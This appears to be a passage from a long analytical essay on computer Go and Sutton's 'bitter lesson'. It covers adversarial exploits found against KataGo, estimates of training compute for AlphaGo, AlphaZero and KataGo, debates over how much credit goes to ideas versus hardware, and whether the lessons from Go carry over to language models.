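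They also found an attack that does not involve rings. KataGo gives up two stones as if it could immediately capture one back, but the rule against repeating a position forbids the recapture, and one of the adversary's dead groups comes back to life. The attack won 91 per cent of games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits, though it worked less well against deeper search. KataGo made this mistake even though its network has an input that marks the moves this rule forbids in the current position.

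### Skill without the concept?

In *David beats Go-liath*, Marcus takes Pelrine's games as confirmation of his long-held doubt about whether AlphaGo understood Go deeply or relied on massive data. He argues that nobody can be sure such programs will extend what they know to new circumstances, and that deep learning does not entail "conceptual depth". The forum post makes the more specific point that liberties, live groups and dead groups are fundamental concepts in Go. A player who has the concept of a group knows that a group's shape doesn't affect how its liberties are counted.

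The repair results are better evidence for this view than Pelrine's wins are. A program could lose to an unfamiliar trick once and then learn the general lesson, but KataGo had thousands of chances to learn it and still lost to a slightly different ring. KataGo does judge ordinary groups in complicated fights better than professionals do, so it goes too far to say that it has no concept of a group. It seems to have learned a method that agrees with the human concept on nearly every group that comes up in normal play but fails on loops.

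Loops are very uncommon in normal games, which explains why self-play missed them. Their rarity is a weaker defense of learning where programs still failed after training on loops, and people rarely encounter loops either.

They have a better answer, which is that a learning program found the weakness without any advice about how to play Go. Professionals had studied with KataGo since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the weakness. Learning to attack a program and training the program against those attacks are both general methods in Sutton's sense. Such training has made KataGo harder to beat, and cheaper computation would allow many more rounds of it. Tseng and colleagues think training against a large enough collection of attacks might fully protect a Go program. They also suggest training a population of different players, which might find such attacks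 without outside help. Neither idea has yet been shown to work in Go.

The hand-built programs were better than KataGo at counting liberties, though they were not sounder overall. Müller had beaten Many Faces in much the same way as Pelrine beat KataGo. Programs of that generation used a simple procedure that counts the liberties of any group exactly, including one that forms a ring. Wang and colleagues put GNU Go at 10 to 11 kyu on KGS, six or seven ranks above the adversary that beat KataGo. Going by those ranks, GNU Go should usually beat the adversary, although it would have no chance against KataGo itself.

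The experiments contradict the idea that more of the same self-play, or more search, removes such gaps with any practical amount of computing. They partly support more varied training. Hand-coded repairs have had mixed results. One worked on ladders, where people knew the fault and had an exact procedure for it, while another stopped early passing but caused blunders in seki. An obvious next test would be to give the network the full liberty count of every group, however large, which was not among Tseng and colleagues' three defences. This might well fix the weakness with rings, but it would not stop KataGo from giving away the two stones.

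## How much of the progress came from computation and how much from new ideas?

Better chips, larger budgets and better algorithms reached computer Go in the same years, so the order of events doesn't show which of them made the programs strong. Sutton gives most of the credit to computation. To judge that claim, we need to know how much computation each program used for training and how much for play, because just after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the amount used for training rose while the amount used for play fell.

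### What each program used

The research institute Epoch AI estimates in its database of well-known AI systems that training the AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui took $3.8\times10^{20}$ operations (mostly additions and multiplications), and training the version that beat Lee took $1.9\times10^{21}$. OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) found that training AlphaGo Zero took more than 300,000 times as much computation as training AlexNet, an influential image-recognition network from 2012. A direct count for AlexNet gives $4.7\times10^{17}$ operations, so AlphaGo Zero needed at least $1.4\times10^{23}$.

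DeepMind published enough detail for a rough check. Nearly all the work in a self-play run goes into evaluating positions during the games. In a network of AlphaZero's size, one layer makes 361 × 256 × 256 × 9 multiplications and as many additions, about 430 million operations. With 40 such layers, one evaluation takes about 17 billion. AlphaZero played 21 million games at 800 simulations a move. If a game lasts 200 moves, that makes

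$$21\times10^{6}\times 200\times 800\times 1.7\times10^{10}\approx 6\times10^{22}$$

The same calculation gives about $3\times10^{22}$ for the three-day run of AlphaGo Zero and $3\times10^{23}$ for the 40-day run, which used a network twice as deep. The second figure is about twice OpenAI's estimate, which is tolerable agreement because OpenAI aims only to be right within a factor of two or three.

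Epoch AI lists AlphaZero's training computation at $1.1\times10^{20}$ operations, about 500 times less than this sum. DeepMind updated AlphaZero's network 700,000 times on batches of 4,096 positions, which alone took about $1.5\times10^{20}$ operations. So Epoch AI's figure probably leaves out the self-play games, which used almost all of the computation.

Jane Street reports that a 2019 KataGo training run used up to 28 V100 graphics processors for 19 days. A V100 is rated at about 14 trillion operations a second. If the chips reached a third of that, the fraction OpenAI usually assumes, the run took about $2\times10^{20}$ operations.

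| Program | Training compute (operations) | Basis | Hardware during play |
|---|---|---|---|
| MoGo, 2007 | Almost none | Mostly hand-written rules | Ordinary processors, about 4,300 playouts a second |
| AlphaGo, Fan Hui version | $3.8\times10^{20}$ | Epoch AI | 176 graphics processors and 1,202 ordinary ones |
| AlphaGo, Lee Sedol version | $1.9\times10^{21}$ | Epoch AI | 48 tensor processing units |
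| AlphaGo Zero, 3 days | About $3\times10^{22}$ | Games and network size | 4 tensor processing units |
| AlphaGo Zero, 40 days | $1.4$ to $3\times10^{23}$ | OpenAI; games and network size | 4 tensor processing units |
| AlphaZero | About $6\times10^{22}$ | Games and network size | 4 tensor processing units |
| KataGo, 2019 | About $2\times10^{20}$ | Chips and days | One graphics processor is enough for superhuman play |

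### Less hardware in the match, far more before it

AlphaGo Zero beat the Lee version 100–0 with a twelfth of its chips. Anyone who measured progress by the computer in the match room would have to conclude that computation had gone down and ideas had done everything. But the three-day training run used about 14 times as many operations as the Lee version's, and the 40-day run over a hundred times as many. (Epoch AI's figure for the Lee version may also leave out self-play, in which case these ratios are too high.)

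Computation in training and computation during play can replace each other because training stores the results of search in the network. After training, the network can immediately suggest a move that took a search of 1,600 simulations to find during self-play. Training is done once, and every later game uses the result. The three-day run used about $2.5\times10^{22}$ more operations than the Lee version's training. In a game with two hours for each side, AlphaGo Zero used 44 fewer chips, which at their rated speed of 92 trillion operations a second saved about $2.9\times10^{19}$ operations. The savings would therefore equal the extra training after about 900 games.

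This supports Sutton's view that learning is a way to use massive computation, but not his explanation that the computation comes from its falling cost. OpenAI found that the computation used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. Had it doubled every two years, the traditional pace of Moore's law, it would have grown sevenfold instead of more than 300,000-fold. Custom chips explain part of the difference, but OpenAI attributes most of it to researchers who found ways to use more chips at once and were willing to pay for them. At the two-year pace, a run the size of AlphaGo Zero's would not have become as affordable as AlexNet's until about 2048.

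An idea also made it possible to use so much computation. Beyond a certain number, extra chips do little to speed up ordinary training. OpenAI lists expert iteration, the general name for the kind of training loop AlphaGo Zero uses, among the techniques that raised this limit. Thousands of chips can play separate games at the same time, so the method could use computation that would have been wasted on AlphaGo's supervised training.

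### Two attempts to divide the credit

Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, estimated total progress in each field and subtracted what faster hardware would have given. For Go, she used ratings from the online server KGS, the handicap matches at the Ing Cup, and estimates by Fotland and a Go wiki. On these data, programs had improved by about one stone a year for three decades. In tests of three Monte Carlo programs, doubling the computation added roughly 100 Elo points, with diminishing returns. Grace concluded that hardware could account for around half of the progress.

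If each doubling in hardware speed is worth one stone, or about 100 Elo points, and speed doubles every two years, then hardware accounts for about 50 of the 100 points that programs gained each year. But the leading programs were hand-built for two of the three decades, and many of them gained little from faster machines, so hardware's share before 2006 was probably smaller. Some of the apparent progress in software after 2006 came from hardware, because developers could enter KGS tournaments with any computer and tended to use better ones for the important events.

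One test that Grace cites measures the effect of ideas directly. It compared two Monte Carlo programs in the same year, and MoGo with 64 playouts a move was about as strong as FatMan with 1,024. The difference between the programs was worth a factor of 16 in computation.

Thompson and colleagues collected 104 Go programs from 1990 onwards, along with the speed of the hardware each ran on, and worked out ratings from games against people. They then fitted a straight line to the ratings against the logarithm of the speed. They concluded that computing power explains 49 per cent of the variation in performance, meaning that 49 per cent of the variance in ratings is associated with differences in speed.

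Computing power can statistically explain progress that it did not cause. If programmers doubled their hardware every year, and the extra hardware added nothing to playing strength, but they also found one idea a year worth 80 rating points, strength would rise by exactly 80 points with each doubling. Computing power would then "explain" 100 per cent of the progress. Thompson and colleagues partly concede this when they write of computing power "(and implicitly the algorithm changes needed to harness it)".

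The share attributed to computation also depends on the calculation. Using the logarithm of the rating raises it to 63 per cent. Comparing changes from one program to the next, which guards against reading a link into two trends that merely rise together, lowers it to 24 per cent. A third method multiplies the slope of the line, 246 points for each tenfold increase in computing power, by the yearly growth in computing power, about 0.29 powers of ten. This gives 71 points a year, so computation would account for 85 per cent of the estimated average gain of 84 points a year since the 1970s.

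Their data allow for a large contribution from ideas. A typical program lies almost 400 points above or below the line, which at 246 points per factor of ten corresponds to 40 times the computation. Their measure also leaves out training, because it records the machine's speed and not how long a network learned. Based on the line, AlphaGo Zero should have been about 265 points weaker than the Lee version because it had a twelfth of the chips, but DeepMind rated it 1,446 points stronger.

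Their figures for the growth of computing power in Go also conflict. They give a factor of a hundred billion since 1990 in one place and 390 million in another. Only the smaller figure fits the growth rate they report, 95 per cent a year.

Thompson and colleagues argue that computation caused the progress. Their reasons are that engineers had run experiments showing that it helps, and that owners would not have paid so much for machines that made no difference. This is right for a single program, since MoGo got stronger with more playouts. But the spending followed the ideas, as the cost of the computers used for Go first jumped in 2008, after MoGo's developers had adopted Monte Carlo tree search and could put a supercomputer to use.

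Their chess data show that the method can badly underestimate the contribution of ideas. Computing power explains 88 per cent of the variation there, which leaves 12 per cent for everything else. Yet they also cite a study which found that a modern chess program, slowed to the speed of a 1994 personal computer, would have played at Kasparov's level. Deep Blue needed a supercomputer to do that in 1997. If ideas contributed that much in chess, 12 per cent is far too low. But the improvements in software also depended on computation, because developers of modern chess programs chose many of them by playing huge numbers of test games on later hardware.

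### Comparing programs at equal strength or equal cost

A better way to measure the contribution of new ideas is to fix the level of play and see how much less computation a newer method needs to reach it. OpenAI calls this algorithmic efficiency. For example, KataGo needed about one-fiftieth of the computation that ELF OpenGo used to reach a similar level.

Better methods also produced a much stronger program from roughly the same computation within four years. According to the estimates in the table, KataGo's 2019 run took about half as many operations as the AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui, the European champion. Yet KataGo, trained without human games, reached the level of ELF OpenGo, which had beaten leading professionals, any of whom would have been expected to beat Fan Hui. The conclusion holds even if the estimates are wrong by a factor of three.

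KataGo still depended on earlier large-scale computation. Wu started from the network design and training loop of AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind had shown to work by using a thousand times as much computation. A small team could then look for ways to improve the efficiency of a method it knew would succeed. A comparison of the finished programs leaves out this contribution from DeepMind's experiments.

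Eric Jang, a former robotics researcher at Google who rebuilt AlphaGo with modern tools, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2026 that work which once took a research team and millions of dollars now takes a few thousand dollars of rented computing, a drop of roughly 1,000-fold. He credits KataGo with a factor of 40. If the price of computation halved every two years from 2017 to 2026, it fell by a factor of about 23, and the two factors multiply to 920, close to the total drop. On a logarithmic scale, this attributes slightly more than half of the saving to ideas, which is close to Grace's estimate for a different period.

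The agreement is partly luck. Jang's amounts are round numbers, he did not claim that a program built for a few thousand dollars would match AlphaGo Zero, and the price of computation for neural networks may have fallen faster than assumed here.

Progress in Go was also less steady than such averages suggest. KataGo reached ELF OpenGo's level about eighteen months after DeepMind announced AlphaZero. Cutting the computation by a factor of 50 in that time means halving it about every three months. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects estimates for language models that give a halving time of six to eight months. The figure for Go rests on one developer improving a method whose inventors had not tried to make it efficient, so it is not a trend.

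### Did human ingenuity only move elsewhere?

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton within about a week in *A Better Lesson*. He argued that people still put their intelligence into AI systems, but in "a different place and form". In his main example, image recognition, people design a convolutional network so that it recognises an object anywhere in the picture. They also choose the rest of the network, create the training data and decide how the training will run. Brooks called it "sleight of hand" to say that such a system succeeds without human help. He wanted researchers to count everything a solution requires, including human work, electricity and money.

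Shimon Whiteson, a reinforcement learning researcher at Oxford, gave a related reply on Twitter in 2019. He agreed that many attempts to build in knowledge had failed, but said that successful systems contain a lot of built-in knowledge that did work, such as convolution. He saw the question as which knowledge to build in and how, not whether to build it in.

The record in Go supports them on the facts. DeepMind gained about 1,200 Elo points by switching to residual blocks and a single network for moves and evaluation, with the same training games and search. Cheaper computation alone would not have produced those designs. Monte Carlo tree search also had to be invented, which happened thirteen years after Gobble.

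Sutton can accept all this. He writes that human knowledge became counterproductive in speech recognition once massive computation was available and "a means was found to put it to good use", which implies that somebody had to find the means. He objects to ingenuity spent on the content of a particular problem, and most of the work that Brooks points to is more general. Residual blocks came from image recognition and contain no knowledge of Go, and the UCT formula came from the study of gambling on slot machines with unknown odds.

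Sutton's essay underrates how scarce methods for using computation can be. Monte Carlo tree search was found late, after there were machines that could run it. Sutton's claim that the use of computation is "the only thing that matters in the long run" suggests that such methods will be found once the machines exist.

Brooks argued that the total cost of a method should be counted, and by that measure KataGo does better than AlphaZero. He also feared that learning everything from data would put AI research out of reach for universities and individuals. This happened in Go for about two years, until cheaper training allowed individuals to take part again.

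A commenter on his post proposed, as a compromise, encoding knowledge that rules out wrong solutions but not right ones. In Go, the rule against filling one's own eyes comes close to this, but the symmetry that some programmers built into their networks' pattern detectors also ruled out useful shapes.

### Would the ideas have won on the hardware of 1995?

If ideas were the bottleneck, a programmer who took them back to 1995 should have been able to win with the computers of that time. Whether that would have worked depends on which of the two main ideas the programmer took, tree search with playouts or deep convolutional networks.

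If processor speed doubled every two years, processors became roughly 64 times faster between 1995 and 2007. MoGo's 4,300 playouts a second would have been about 67 on a 1995 machine, so 3,000 playouts would have taken about 45 seconds. With that many playouts a move, MoGo with its hand-written rules and RAVE won 60.5 per cent of its small-board games against GNU Go, one of the best hand-built programs of the decade after 1995. So Monte Carlo tree search could probably have won on the small board in 1995, or within a few years if processors improved faster than assumed. Apart from the hand-written rules, the only thing programmers lacked at the time was the idea for the method.

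An ordinary computer would have been too slow to compete on the full board. In 2007 Crazy Stone won 37.5 per cent of its full-board games against GNU Go, which puts it 89 Elo points behind. Even if each doubling of computation were worth only 100 points, a low figure for programs with so few playouts, 64 times less computation (six doublings) would have left Crazy Stone almost 700 points behind, winning about 2 per cent of its games. A laboratory with a parallel computer of a hundred or so processors might have recovered most of that loss. IBM was building such a machine for chess, but no one built one for Go.

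For deep networks, the idea was there and the computation was not. Yann LeCun and his colleagues trained a convolutional network to read handwritten postcodes in 1989, with about $1.5\times10^{12}$ operations by Epoch AI's estimate. TD-Gammon, a backgammon program from IBM that learned by self-play, used $1.8\times10^{13}$ in 1992. KataGo's run took about ten million times as much as that, and it was a very economical one. The fastest supercomputer of 1995 managed about 170 billion operations a second, so it would have needed

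$$\frac{2\times10^{20}}{1.7\times10^{11}}\approx 1.2\times10^{9}\ \text{seconds}$$

or 37 years, to train KataGo.

Playing with a finished network would have been much easier than training one. One evaluation by AlphaGo's policy network takes about 3 billion operations, so a good workstation of 1995, at 100 million operations a second, could have chosen a move in half a minute. Even without search, that network was more than 1,000 Elo points stronger than GNU Go, so it would have easily beaten every program of 1995. But nobody could have trained it in 1995, and the online server that supplied its human games did not open until about 2000.

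Sutton's account fits deep learning in Go well, because researchers had the general method early and had to wait for powerful enough computers. It fits Monte Carlo tree search less well, because on the small board computers were probably powerful enough before researchers had the method.

Sara Hooker, a machine learning researcher, named this kind of luck in her essay *The Hardware Lottery* (2020). An idea wins the hardware lottery when it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, rather than because it is better than the alternatives. Neural networks are her main example. Researchers had worked out the essential parts by the end of the 1980s, but the networks ran slowly on ordinary processors. They became successful when people began training them on graphics processors, which manufacturers had developed for video games.

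Her argument complicates the phrase "methods that scale with computation", because how well a method scales depends on the chips available. AlphaGo ran its playouts on ordinary processors and its networks on graphics processors. Graphics processors are well suited to the long series of multiplications in a network, but they handle playouts badly because playouts consist of many small decisions that depend on one another. The networks' advantage grew when Google built chips specially for them, and DeepMind dropped playouts a year and a half after the match with Lee.

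Hardware doesn't seem to explain why the networks judged moves better, though. Fuego ran at least 100,000 playouts for each move. On the full board that is tens of millions of simulated moves and, at a hundred instructions each, several billion instructions, about as many operations as a single evaluation by AlphaGo's policy network. Even with about the same compute to choose a move, the network without search was 369 points stronger than Fuego.

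The hardware lottery mattered in training. On ordinary processors, the policy network that DeepMind trained in three weeks would have taken a year or more, and a self-play run like AlphaGo Zero's would have been infeasible. Methods that suit neither kind of chip may face the same limit. A Go program built on one of them would have had to compete with less than a hundredth of AlphaGo's computation, and its failure would have looked like evidence against the idea.

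## Do the conclusions from Go carry over to the rest of AI?

AlphaZero's method moved from Go to chess and shogi almost unchanged, and MuZero extended it to Atari. But all of these games run inside a computer, and Go is unusually well suited to search and self-play. Sarah Dean (2026) writes in *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* that from a technical perspective, the only problem with Go is scale.

### What Go offers a learning program

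Go helps a program in four ways.

1. The rules are exact. A program can work out the position after any sequence of moves without error, however deep it searches.
2. The rules also serve as a free simulator. A game needs no board, opponent or referee, and AlphaGo's playout policy chose a move every two microseconds.
3. Every game has a clear winner, which the program can compute for itself. Nobody has to judge whether it played well.
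4. Practice is unlimited and harmless. AlphaGo Zero played 29 million games, and its blunders cost only computing time.

Go also helps by having two players, because self-play then always gives the program an opponent of its own strength. A program learning to drive a car has no such opponent.

AlphaGo Zero's training depends on these properties together. Because the simulator is exact, the search usually finds better moves than the network proposes, so the program gets a corrected answer for every position it plays. Language models that learn by trial and error usually get much less feedback. According to the Dwarkesh Podcast's episode with Eric Jang, such a model may write more than 100,000 tokens (fragments of words) before reaching an answer, and simple training methods then have to work out which of them helped. AlphaGo's self-play policy network learned in this cruder way in 2016, with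 every move by the winner getting the same credit.

Dean lists what DeepMind's methods achieved outside games. MuZero's general method improved video compression at YouTube and memory allocation on chips by about 4 per cent each. DeepMind also specialised AlphaGo's method for individual problems, which brought gains of 5 to 30 per cent in chip layout, matrix multiplication, sorting routines and olympiad mathematics. In all of these problems a computer can score an attempt, and a bad attempt does no damage.

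Demis Hassabis, who heads DeepMind, wrote *From games to biology and beyond* (2026) for the tenth anniversary of the Lee Sedol match. He presents AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and AlphaEvolve, which looks for better computer code, as results of AlphaGo's breakthrough. Dean thinks that neither descends conceptually from AlphaGo, despite the names. She is right at least about AlphaFold, which learned from protein structures that laboratories had worked out over decades and had no simulator that could confirm a new prediction.

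### Where the simulator is missing

The table compares Go with some problems that lack one or more of its advantages.

| Problem | Exact simulator | Clear result | Cheap, harmless practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go, chess | The rules | Win, loss or draw | Yes |
| Proofs in a formal language | A proof checker | The checker accepts the proof or rejects it | Yes |
| Ordering goods on a website | Only a copy of the site that somebody builds | The order arrives or it doesn't | Only on the copy |
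| Steering the beam of a particle collider | Approximate models | The beam stays on course or it doesn't | No |
| Advising a person | None | People disagree | No |

The collider example comes from a panel discussion described in *The pros and cons of reinforcement learning in physical science* (Harris, 2025). Thea Klaeboe Åarrestad, who works on an experiment at CERN's Large Hadron Collider, said that a program could in principle learn to control the magnets that keep the protons on their path, which a person does now. But a mistake would send the protons into the wall and melt the beam pipe. Kyle Cranmer, a particle physicist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, concluded more generally that reinforcement learning does well when experiments are fast and essentially free, as they were for AlphaGo. David Silver, who led AlphaGo and was also on the panel, agreed that it suits problems where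 a program can learn from small mistakes how to avoid big ones.

An easily checked result isn't enough by itself for AI to improve quickly at a task. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, from June 2026, Dwarkesh Patel asks why AI has improved more slowly at using websites and apps than at coding and mathematics, although a computer can easily check whether an order went through. He argues that the task must also be "grindable", meaning that thousands of copies of the program can attempt it in parallel from the same starting point. A thousand copies can each work on an identical software project, but Amazon would detect and block them if they all tried the same checkout page. Patel also mentions other causes, such as a shortage of good training data with images, and he has no experiment that separates their effects.

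Developers can build copies of websites, but this takes a lot of human work. In *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says* (Kantrowitz, 2026), a product manager at Scale AI, which sells training data and services to AI developers, said that more than half of its training work now involved reinforcement learning, up from probably less than a quarter six months earlier. To teach a model to use a banking site, Scale AI's staff have to lay out almost every step a customer might take. Go programmers didn't have to do this, because the rules of Go fit on a page. A general learning method therefore still depends on human knowledge of banking, but that knowledge now goes into the practice environment instead of the program. Scale AI has a commercial interest in describing the work this way, but its account matches Patel's.

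### When data is scarce

Max Welling, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, replied to Sutton in April 2019 with a short paper, *Do we still need models or just more data and compute?* He started from a basic result in statistics, the trade-off between bias and variance. A learning program with few built-in assumptions can fit almost anything, so with little data it will fit the random quirks of its examples. Built-in assumptions restrict what it can learn, which helps when examples are scarce and may hurt when they are plentiful. Welling concluded that people can rely on the data when there is enough of it and otherwise have to fill the gaps with what they know.

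He was not neutral, since his own research included networks with built-in symmetries, according to the description of his TWIML podcast interview a few weeks later. But the history of Go supports his point. AlphaGo's value network judged new positions badly until it was trained on self-play games, and AlphaZero probably made up for not using the board's symmetry by playing more games. A medical researcher with scans of 500 patients can't get scans of another 1,500 by running a program for longer.

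Nielsen collected examples from physics. Cranmer told him that ordinary deep learning is close to hopeless on some problems but works once people build in the symmetries. One example is calculations in lattice field theory, which describes particles on a grid of points in space and time. Cranmer thought that learning the symmetries from data might take exponentially more data and computation, though he was unsure about "exponentially". Danilo Rezende of DeepMind agreed and suggested that the bitter lesson applies more in fields where human knowledge is weak or hard to express mathematically.

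Most human knowledge of Go is of that kind, since its rules of thumb have exceptions that programmers could not list. A symmetry of nature, by contrast, has no exceptions, and a programmer can state it in a line. A little of what people know about Go is also exact, such as the outcome of a ladder, and there the hand-coded procedure did better than learning from 20 million games of self-play. Rezende's boundary therefore fits Go better than any rule that treats all human knowledge alike.

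### Chess, Sutton's other example

Sutton's essay pairs Go with chess. He writes that the methods that beat Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive, deep search, while most computer chess researchers had been trying to use human understanding of the game. Nielsen replies that Deep Blue used both search and human knowledge. It examined about 200 million positions a second on custom-built chips and evaluated them with about 8,000 features, many of which came from chess experts.

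One of these features concerned rooks. A rook is strong on an open file, a column of the board where no pawn blocks its way. Deep Blue's developers gave a rook about half the value of an open file when the pawn blocking it was Deep Blue's own and could capture an enemy pawn. In their account of the program, they called this feature critically important in the second game against Kasparov. Other features came from expert analysis of games that earlier versions had lost. Deep Blue resembled MoGo more than AlphaZero because it combined a general search with a great deal of human knowledge.

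Nielsen guesses that a program built on AlphaZero's method in 1997 would have lost badly to Deep Blue. He says he has no evidence, but a rough calculation supports him. AlphaZero played 44 million training games of chess. At 800 simulations a move, 100 moves a game and 3 billion operations for each evaluation on the smaller board, that comes to

$$44\times10^{6}\times 100\times 800\times 3\times10^{9}\approx 10^{22}$$

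operations. The fastest supercomputer of 1997 managed about a trillion operations a second, so the run would have taken it more than 300 years. Matching Deep Blue would take much less than the full run, but even a hundredth of it would have occupied the largest machine in the world for three years.

In chess, "the long run" lasted about twenty years, from Deep Blue to AlphaZero in 2017. Throughout that period, the best programs combined search with an evaluation function that people had written.

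After 2017 chess took a different course from Go. Volunteers built Leela Chess Zero on AlphaZero's published method, but Stockfish, which AlphaZero had beaten, kept its alpha-beta search, a method AlphaZero did not use. In August 2020 Stockfish's developers added a small neural network of a type that Yu Nasu had invented for shogi programs. ChessBase's *Hassabis on chess and AI* (2026) says that all modern chess engines are based on AlphaZero, which is fair for Leela Chess Zero but misleading for Stockfish.

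The network's design takes advantage of how chess works. Its inputs record where every piece stands in relation to a king. A normal move changes only a few of these inputs, so the program updates the first layer's result instead of recomputing it. This makes the network fast enough to evaluate millions of positions a second on an ordinary processor. In the developers' tests, it made Stockfish about 90 Elo points stronger. Stockfish used the network alongside its hand-written evaluation for a few years, until version 16.1 removed the hand-written one in 2024.

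The first of these networks learned to predict the scores Stockfish gave after a moderately deep search with the hand-written evaluation that the network would replace. Later networks learned largely from games that Leela had played against itself.

Stockfish's search still contains a lot of hand-coded knowledge. For example, to save time, the program stops examining a line if a player would be doing well even after passing a turn. This fails in some endgames where having to move is a disadvantage, so the developers wrote in exceptions. They propose rules like these themselves but use computation to select them, keeping a change only if the program wins enough test games with it.

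Chess therefore supports half of Sutton's claim. Learned evaluation replaced hand-written evaluation, as it did in Go. But a search that people have tuned to chess for decades has remained competitive with AlphaZero's more general search. Stockfish has won most seasons of the main computer championship since 2020, ahead of Leela. The comparison is imperfect because Stockfish runs on ordinary processors and Leela on graphics processors, and there is no agreed way to equate their computing power.

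### Could anything refute the lesson?

Sutton never says how long the long run is. Nielsen complains that "ultimately" could mean 5, 20 or 100 years, and that it doesn't help anyone choose a method for the next decade. Whenever a program with human knowledge is ahead, a defender of the lesson can say that general methods haven't had enough time yet.

In Patel's September 2025 interview *Richard Sutton*, Sutton called the lesson an observation about one 70-year period that might not hold for the next 70. Read that way, it can be checked against the historical record, but no future result could count against it. But earlier in the interview, Sutton predicted that systems that learn from experience will overtake language models, and said this would be another instance of the lesson.

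*The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs* (Rogers, 2026) distinguishes two readings of Sutton's essay. On the "hard" reading, scale is all you need. The history of Go refutes this, since neither Monte Carlo tree search nor residual blocks came from adding hardware. On the "soft" reading, methods that rely on human knowledge have historically lost to methods that rely on computation. Whether that is true depends on which cases one counts, and Sutton chose four that fit. Nielsen gives counterexamples. Nobody uses deep learning to build operating systems or pocket calculators, and better algorithms have brought far more progress in factoring large integers than faster machines have. Nielsen thinks that dismissing these cases as not AI problems defines AI as whatever human understanding has failed to solve, which would make the lesson true by definition.

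The lesson also assumes that computation keeps getting cheaper. Brooks objected in 2019 that some computer architects saw the doubling time for computation on a single chip stretching from one year to twenty. Nielsen expected a gradual slowdown but guessed that computation per dollar might still grow by a factor of a million over the next few decades. That is about twenty doublings, which would take 40 years at one every two years and 400 years at one every twenty, so Brooks and Nielsen disagree about whether researchers could see such gains within their careers.

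A fair test would compare two versions of a program, one with a piece of knowledge and one without it, at many levels of performance. Let $C_1(s)$ be the computation that the version with the knowledge needs to reach level $s$, and $C_0(s)$ the computation that the other version needs. The compute equivalent at that level is

$$r(s) = \frac{C_0(s)}{C_1(s)}$$

Sutton predicts that $r(s)$ falls to 1 or below as $s$ rises. If it settles at 4, the knowledge gives a lasting fourfold saving, and if it rises, the prediction is wrong over the tested range. The experimenter would have to choose the knowledge and the range beforehand and put the same effort into tuning both versions. MoGo's developers did not do this, but their results suggest that $r$ was roughly constant for their patterns and rose for the nakade rule. Nobody has published such a curve for KataGo's Go inputs.

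Outside Go, *Does equivariance matter at scale?* (Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues, 2024) comes close to this design. It compares two kinds of transformer that learn to predict how rigid objects move and collide. One has the symmetries of space built in, so that rotating the whole scene rotates the prediction, and the other has to learn them. Brehmer and colleagues varied the size of the networks, the length of training and the number of examples. The built-in symmetry helped when there were few examples, but the plain network caught up when it trained for long enough on rotated copies of the data. When both networks had the same amount of computation, the one with the symmetry did better at every amount they tested. So over this range, more computation alone would not have removed the advantage. The study covers only one simulated problem, and the built-in knowledge is an exact law of physics.

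Evidence from protein structure prediction points the other way, but it is weaker. Rezende had named protein folding as a field that advanced by combining symmetries with learning, and AlphaFold 2 did have such symmetries built in. In 2024 DeepMind left them out of AlphaFold 3, trained it on randomly rotated structures instead, and got more accurate predictions. But DeepMind had changed much else in the program, so the improvement doesn't show what effect dropping the symmetries had.

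Some papers cite the bitter lesson without testing it. *The Brain's Bitter Lesson* (Jayalath, Landau and colleagues, 2024) describes a program that decodes speech from magnetic recordings of the brain. By pooling nearly 400 hours of recordings from about 900 people, it improved on earlier programs by 15 to 27 per cent. That is a good argument for pooling data, but the training tasks drew on neuroscience.

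*Re-reading The Bitter Lesson* reports a bolder forecast from the computer vision researcher Vincent Sitzmann, who thinks vision programs will eventually stop using even the geometry of camera positions. The forecast would be stronger if it included a date. Camera geometry is as exact as a ladder in Go, so if programs without it overtake programs that use it, given the same amount of computation, that will count against Rezende's boundary.

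### The dispute over human data

The current debate over AlphaGo's lesson is mostly about large language models. These learn first by predicting human text and then, increasingly, by trial and error on tasks whose results a computer can check. The 2016 AlphaGo also learned first from human examples and then by trial and error. Chris Maddison, a member of the original AlphaGo team, told VietNamNet's *10 năm AlphaGo* that language models differ from AlphaGo in some ways but use the same core technology.

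Many people who scale up language models cite Sutton's essay as their justification. When Patel put this to him, Sutton said that language models clearly use massive computation but are also a way of putting in a lot of human knowledge. He expects them to reach the limits of the available text, and systems that get new data from experience to outperform them.

Sutton's main objection is that a language model has no goal outside itself. In his view, a program can only learn if something in the world tells it whether it did the right thing. The final score does this in Go, but nothing does when a model predicts what a person would say next. Patel replied that models had reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad and seemed to have the goal of solving the problems. Sutton accepted that a program can have the goal of finding a proof, but said that mathematics is more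 like planning with known rules, whereas a program has to learn about the physical world by acting in it. He too therefore treats Go and mathematics as special cases.

Patel also asked why developers could not start with a language model and then let it learn from experience. Sutton answered that this is not bad in principle, but that in practice "it has always turned out to be bad" because people get locked into the human-knowledge approach.

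That is too strong for Go. AlphaGo and AlphaGo Master both started from human games and beat top professionals, and DeepMind wasn't locked in, since it published a program without human games 19 months after the Lee match. Sutton told Patel that AlphaZero improved on AlphaGo by dropping human knowledge and learning from experience, but Master had already become far stronger than the Lee version without dropping it. (He also said that AlphaZero, unlike AlphaGo, used temporal-difference learning, his own method. In fact AlphaZero's value estimates learned from the final results of games, as AlphaGo's did.)

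In an October 2025 reply on the Dwarkesh Podcast site, Patel borrowed a comparison from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who had likened human text to fossil fuel. Patel argued that although the supply is limited, no civilisation could have gone straight from water wheels to solar panels, and using coal in between did not lead to a dead end. He pointed out that AlphaGo trained on human games and was still superhuman, though AlphaZero later did better without them.

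AlphaGo is a good example of human data doing no lasting harm, but it doesn't show that human data is necessary, as the fuel comparison requires. AlphaGo Zero needed less than a day of self-play to overtake a network trained on human games. Patel's argument therefore depends on how Go differs from the rest of the world. A Go program could quickly replace thousands of years of human play with games against itself, but nobody knows a comparable way to replace what people have written about medicine or law.

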